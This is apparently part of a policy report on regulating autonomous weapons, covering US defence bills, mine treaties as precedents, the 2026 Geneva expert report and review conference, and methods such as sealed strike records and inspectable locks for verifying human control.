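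The House committee's version focuses more on software that advises people. According to Air & Space Forces Association's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, this version would have the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to AI that plans operations, develops targets, matches weapons to them or recommends an engagement. The extension would cover systems such as Maven. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called it a "big change". Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supported legislative oversight but worried that Congress would be slow to loosen restrictions as the technology improved.

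Barrett (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed a much shorter rule for the House bill. It would prohibit the use of AI in offensive lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate levels of human judgement. But the amendment takes its definition of an autonomous weapon from Directive 3000.09 "or any successor regulation", so the Pentagon could narrow the law by rewriting the directive.

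Congress usually settles the final defence bill in December and had apparently not done so by the start of December 2026, so the directive still governs American units.

### Treaties that required a mechanism

International rules have sometimes gone further than the directive and required a particular mechanism. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 dealt with naval contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. It prohibited unanchored mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. Anchored mines had to become harmless if they broke loose, and torpedoes if they missed.

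A drifting mine can't distinguish a warship from a passenger ship. The negotiators limited how long the mine could remain dangerous instead of trying to solve that problem. A timer on the loitering munition would apply the same principle.

The convention was weak in other ways. It required navies without suitable mines to convert their stocks only "as soon as possible", and it did not provide for inspections. It applied to a war only if every state fighting in it had joined, and Russia never signed.

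A later treaty, Amended Protocol II, set maximum failure rates for mines. States adopted it in 1996 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which they now also discuss autonomous weapons. It covers anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, among others. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, such as a battery that runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

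If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days and up to ten may still work after 120. If all 1,000 remain, the backup has to disable 99 per cent of them. The backup is fail-safe because a mine stops working when its battery dies.

| Text | What has to happen | Figure | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Convention VIII, unanchored mines | Mine becomes harmless | Within one hour | None |
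| Hague Convention VIII, torpedoes | Torpedo becomes harmless after a miss | None | None |
| Amended Protocol II, scattered anti-personnel mines | Mine destroys itself, with a backup | 90% within 30 days; all but 1 in 1,000 within 120 days | Annual reports and meetings, no inspectors |
| Geneva draft on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it disables itself | None | None |

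A rule with numerical requirements is easier to test, but the treaty still relies on each state to test its own mines and report honestly. It also let states postpone the requirement for up to nine years.

Many governments decided that this was not enough, and in 1997 they agreed a separate treaty that bans all anti-personnel mines, including those that destroy themselves. The United States, Russia and China have not joined it.

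### What the experts agreed in September 2026

Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, the expert group that meets in Geneva, states should limit the types of target that an autonomous weapon may engage by itself, and how long, where and how many times it may do so. Hardware could enforce all of these limits except the one on types of target.

Two other measures concern mechanisms more directly. One would prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission settings without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This addresses the risk of an AI model departing from its instructions, but it would not have prevented the drone boat accident in California, because a person sent the message that changed the boat's mode.

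Under the other measure, people should be able to deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner and/or" it should have a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a munition with a radio off switch and no timer could satisfy the draft, although jamming would make the switch useless. With "and" alone, the munition would also need a mechanism that works without a radio link.

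The group agreed its final report late on 4 September, after what Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) called intense negotiations. Statements by the chair and Turkey shortly before adoption show some of the changes to the text. According to a United Nations transcript, the characterisation of an autonomous weapon now depended on what a system "is capable of". The chair explained that a weapon's intended purpose and primary function do not matter.

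A munition that can strike without approval would therefore count even if its commander always turned that mode off. A designer could argue that a munition with a physical approval lock falls outside the characterisation, because it can't strike until somebody sends a code. That argument would be much weaker for a software setting, which leaves the capability in the machine.

The chair also distinguished a "specific group of targets", such as one formation the attackers have identified, from a category within which the weapon selects targets itself. A weapon limited to a category still falls under the chair's definition. The chair's phrase closely resembles the Pentagon's "specific target group", which brings the two definitions closer together.

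Turkey's statement shows that the text still contained a paragraph on mission settings, 36(d). Turkey said it understood this paragraph to allow autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within settings that a person had authorised beforehand. On that reading, a munition could switch from waiting for approval to striking without it when its link failed, provided the commander had chosen this before launch.

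Turkey also listed legal reviews among the provisions that used "must", whereas the December draft had said "should". But Turkey insisted that such wording only reflected each state's existing obligations, and that nothing in the text required constant human control.

It is less clear whether the clause on deactivation was kept. The chair's later summary of the agreed elements, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, mentions human control, risk reduction and accountability but not self-destruct mechanisms. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that "important paragraphs" were gone. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean weekly, also reports that the group dropped wording on human control and protection.

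Supporters of a treaty still wanted to use the report. Human Rights Watch (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026) said the report did not fully reflect the progress made but gave states a sufficient basis for negotiations. Before the session, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. Of these, 66 belonged to the convention, just over half of its 128 parties.

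### The November conference

The convention's parties decide by consensus, which lets any one of them block a decision, so a majority was not enough. When they met in Geneva from 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement. The UN General Assembly had already asked the parties to complete the experts' text "with a view to future negotiations", and Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted those negotiations to begin in 2026.

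*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed over the last days of the talks. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon the protocol had become a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by 3.30 a.m.

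The parties finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold writes for an organisation that wants a treaty, but other accounts support the main point. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate".

The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. According to Jurist, states will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The United States or Russia could therefore spend two years helping to write the text and then refuse to make it binding.

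Thöni and the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a significant step forward. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, also praised it but acknowledged that people could view it positively or negatively. The outcome was a failure for anyone who wanted a binding limit on weapons in the near future.

### Do existing laws already cover these weapons?

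The United States favoured voluntary norms at the conference. Russia argued that the law of armed conflict already governs autonomous weapons. Russia had told the September preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions, that the weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control.

Most governments replied that the drafters of those laws did not have automated targeting decisions in mind. Stop Killer Robots announced during the conference that 98 states supported a binding instrument. Jurist describes the same 98 states as "supporting or open to" negotiating one, which is a weaker claim. Britain and China had welcomed the September report, but spoke of finding a mandate everyone could accept and did not call for a treaty.

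A treaty on autonomous weapons could add specific requirements that existing law lacks, such as a maximum flight time or a lock that works without a radio link. Russia is right that the law already forbids an attack on an ambulance, whether a person or a machine selects the target. But the law also already forbade attacks on civilians in 1907 and 1996, and states still found it useful to specify how soon a mine must become harmless.

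The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants more specific rules. In a working paper for the September session, ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. Other autonomous weapons could target only objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks. This would exclude objects that become lawful targets only when an army uses them, such as a farmer's lorry carrying shells.

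This restriction would make the recogniser's task easier, because the software would only have to judge what a vehicle is, which a camera may show, and not what somebody is using it for. Some difficulty would remain, since an army lorry may carry wounded people. Armies would also have to give up some lawful attacks by autonomous weapons, including attacks on civilian vehicles that the enemy has taken over.

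Midway through the conference, the ICRC called on states to act at once to preserve "meaningful human control", and afterwards it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

Løvold concludes that states serious about such rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. Supporters of the 1997 mine ban did so after the 1996 protocol disappointed them, and the ban changed the behaviour of many armies. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be strict, but Russia and the United States would probably stay out.

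### Why software is hard to inspect

The December draft asked states to investigate and report incidents through their own internal mechanisms and did not provide for outside inspectors. Such inspectors might be unable to tell a drone that needs approval for every strike from one that attacks without it, because the two may be the same machine with different settings. Older arms control treaties mostly avoided this problem. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range weapons, for example, inspectors could count the 2,692 missiles that the Soviet Union and the United States destroyed.

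An inspector could record which program a drone carries by calculating the program's cryptographic hash, a short code derived from its contents. If the hash matches at the next visit, the drone has the same program. But the owner could load another program between visits and restore the approved one before the inspector returns.

A matching code also doesn't show how the program behaves. To find out whether the recogniser spares ambulances, the inspector would have to test it on thousands of pictures. Few armies would allow this, because a rival who knows what the recogniser gets wrong could deceive it.

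Hardware is slower to change, but an owner can still swap or remove a part. Inspectors can put a tamper-evident seal on the casing, but they would have to return often to check it.

### Sealed records of human control

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking how a state uses its weapons and relying less on inspecting the weapons themselves. The state would keep a cryptographically sealed record of the human decision behind each attack.

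When an operator approves a strike, the control station could store the picture, the time, the operator's identity and the order. It would send only a hash of that record to an international body. The hash does not reveal the picture or the order, so the state would keep its secrets. If investigators later asked about a strike on a school, the state would give them the record, and they would recalculate the hash and compare it with the one sent earlier. A mismatch would show that somebody had changed the record since the strike.

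At 32 bytes each, hashes for the roughly 820,000 drone strikes that Ukraine counted in 2025 would take up only about 26 megabytes. Investigators could also check a random sample of records. If one strike in 1,000 lacked a human approval in its record, a sample of 3,000 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such strike.

The seal proves only that the record has not changed since it was sealed. A state could use software to press the approve button and then immediately seal the false record. It could also leave a forbidden strike out of the system, so random sampling of the records would never find it. Investigators would need separate evidence of the strike, such as a crater or a video, to notice that a record was missing.

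Even if the record is accurate, the operator may have approved a wrong target because of automation bias. Investigators could spot this more easily if the record included how long the operator looked before approving. The Senate committee's draft would require records of target selection data, which could serve a similar purpose inside the United States, but the requirement is meant for domestic oversight, not to reassure a rival.

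The method works worst for a munition that has lost its communications link, because there is no approval to record at the moment of the strike. The state could seal the commander's order and the munition's permission state before launch, which would show what the commander had allowed. But the munition's own record of what happened after launch would usually be destroyed with it.

### Limits that a rival can inspect

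A 2026 proposal would instead have states build limits into their weapons in a form that rivals can inspect. A simple interlock suits this better than an AI model because an inspector could watch the interlock respond to every combination of inputs without learning anything about the recogniser.

Nuclear arms control offers a precedent for checking compliance. The United States converted its B-1B bombers so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons. Technicians welded metal sleeves into attachment points and removed the connectors that would have carried the arming signal. Russian inspectors could then examine the aircraft under the New START treaty.

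That treaty also produced a dispute about whether conversions could be reversed. Russia said in 2018 that it could not confirm that some other converted American bombers and submarine launch tubes were unable to carry nuclear weapons. Two governments with decades of experience disagreed about a few dozen large aircraft, so they would find it much harder to agree about small drones.

The number of drones would make inspection even harder. If an owner had removed the lock from 1 per cent of a stockpile, inspectors would need to open about 300 randomly chosen drones for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one without a lock. They could do this in a single visit, but armies at war buy small drones by the million and use them quickly, so most would be sent to the front and destroyed between visits. Inspectors would also have to confirm that each lock interrupts the firing circuit, because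 a bypassed lock could look intact in a photograph.

A rival that inspects an approval lock also learns that it can protect its lorries by jamming. States might therefore be more willing to allow inspection of a timer, because knowing the time limit helps an enemy less.

In wartime, each side inspects some of the other's weapons without consent by collecting wreckage. That is how investigators learned that the Zaporizhzhia drone had no antenna. If a treaty required every munition to carry a physical lock, a wreck without one would be evidence of a breach, while a software setting might not survive the explosion. However, the finder is usually the enemy, who could remove a lock before photographing the wreck. The evidence would be much more credible if neutral investigators collected it.
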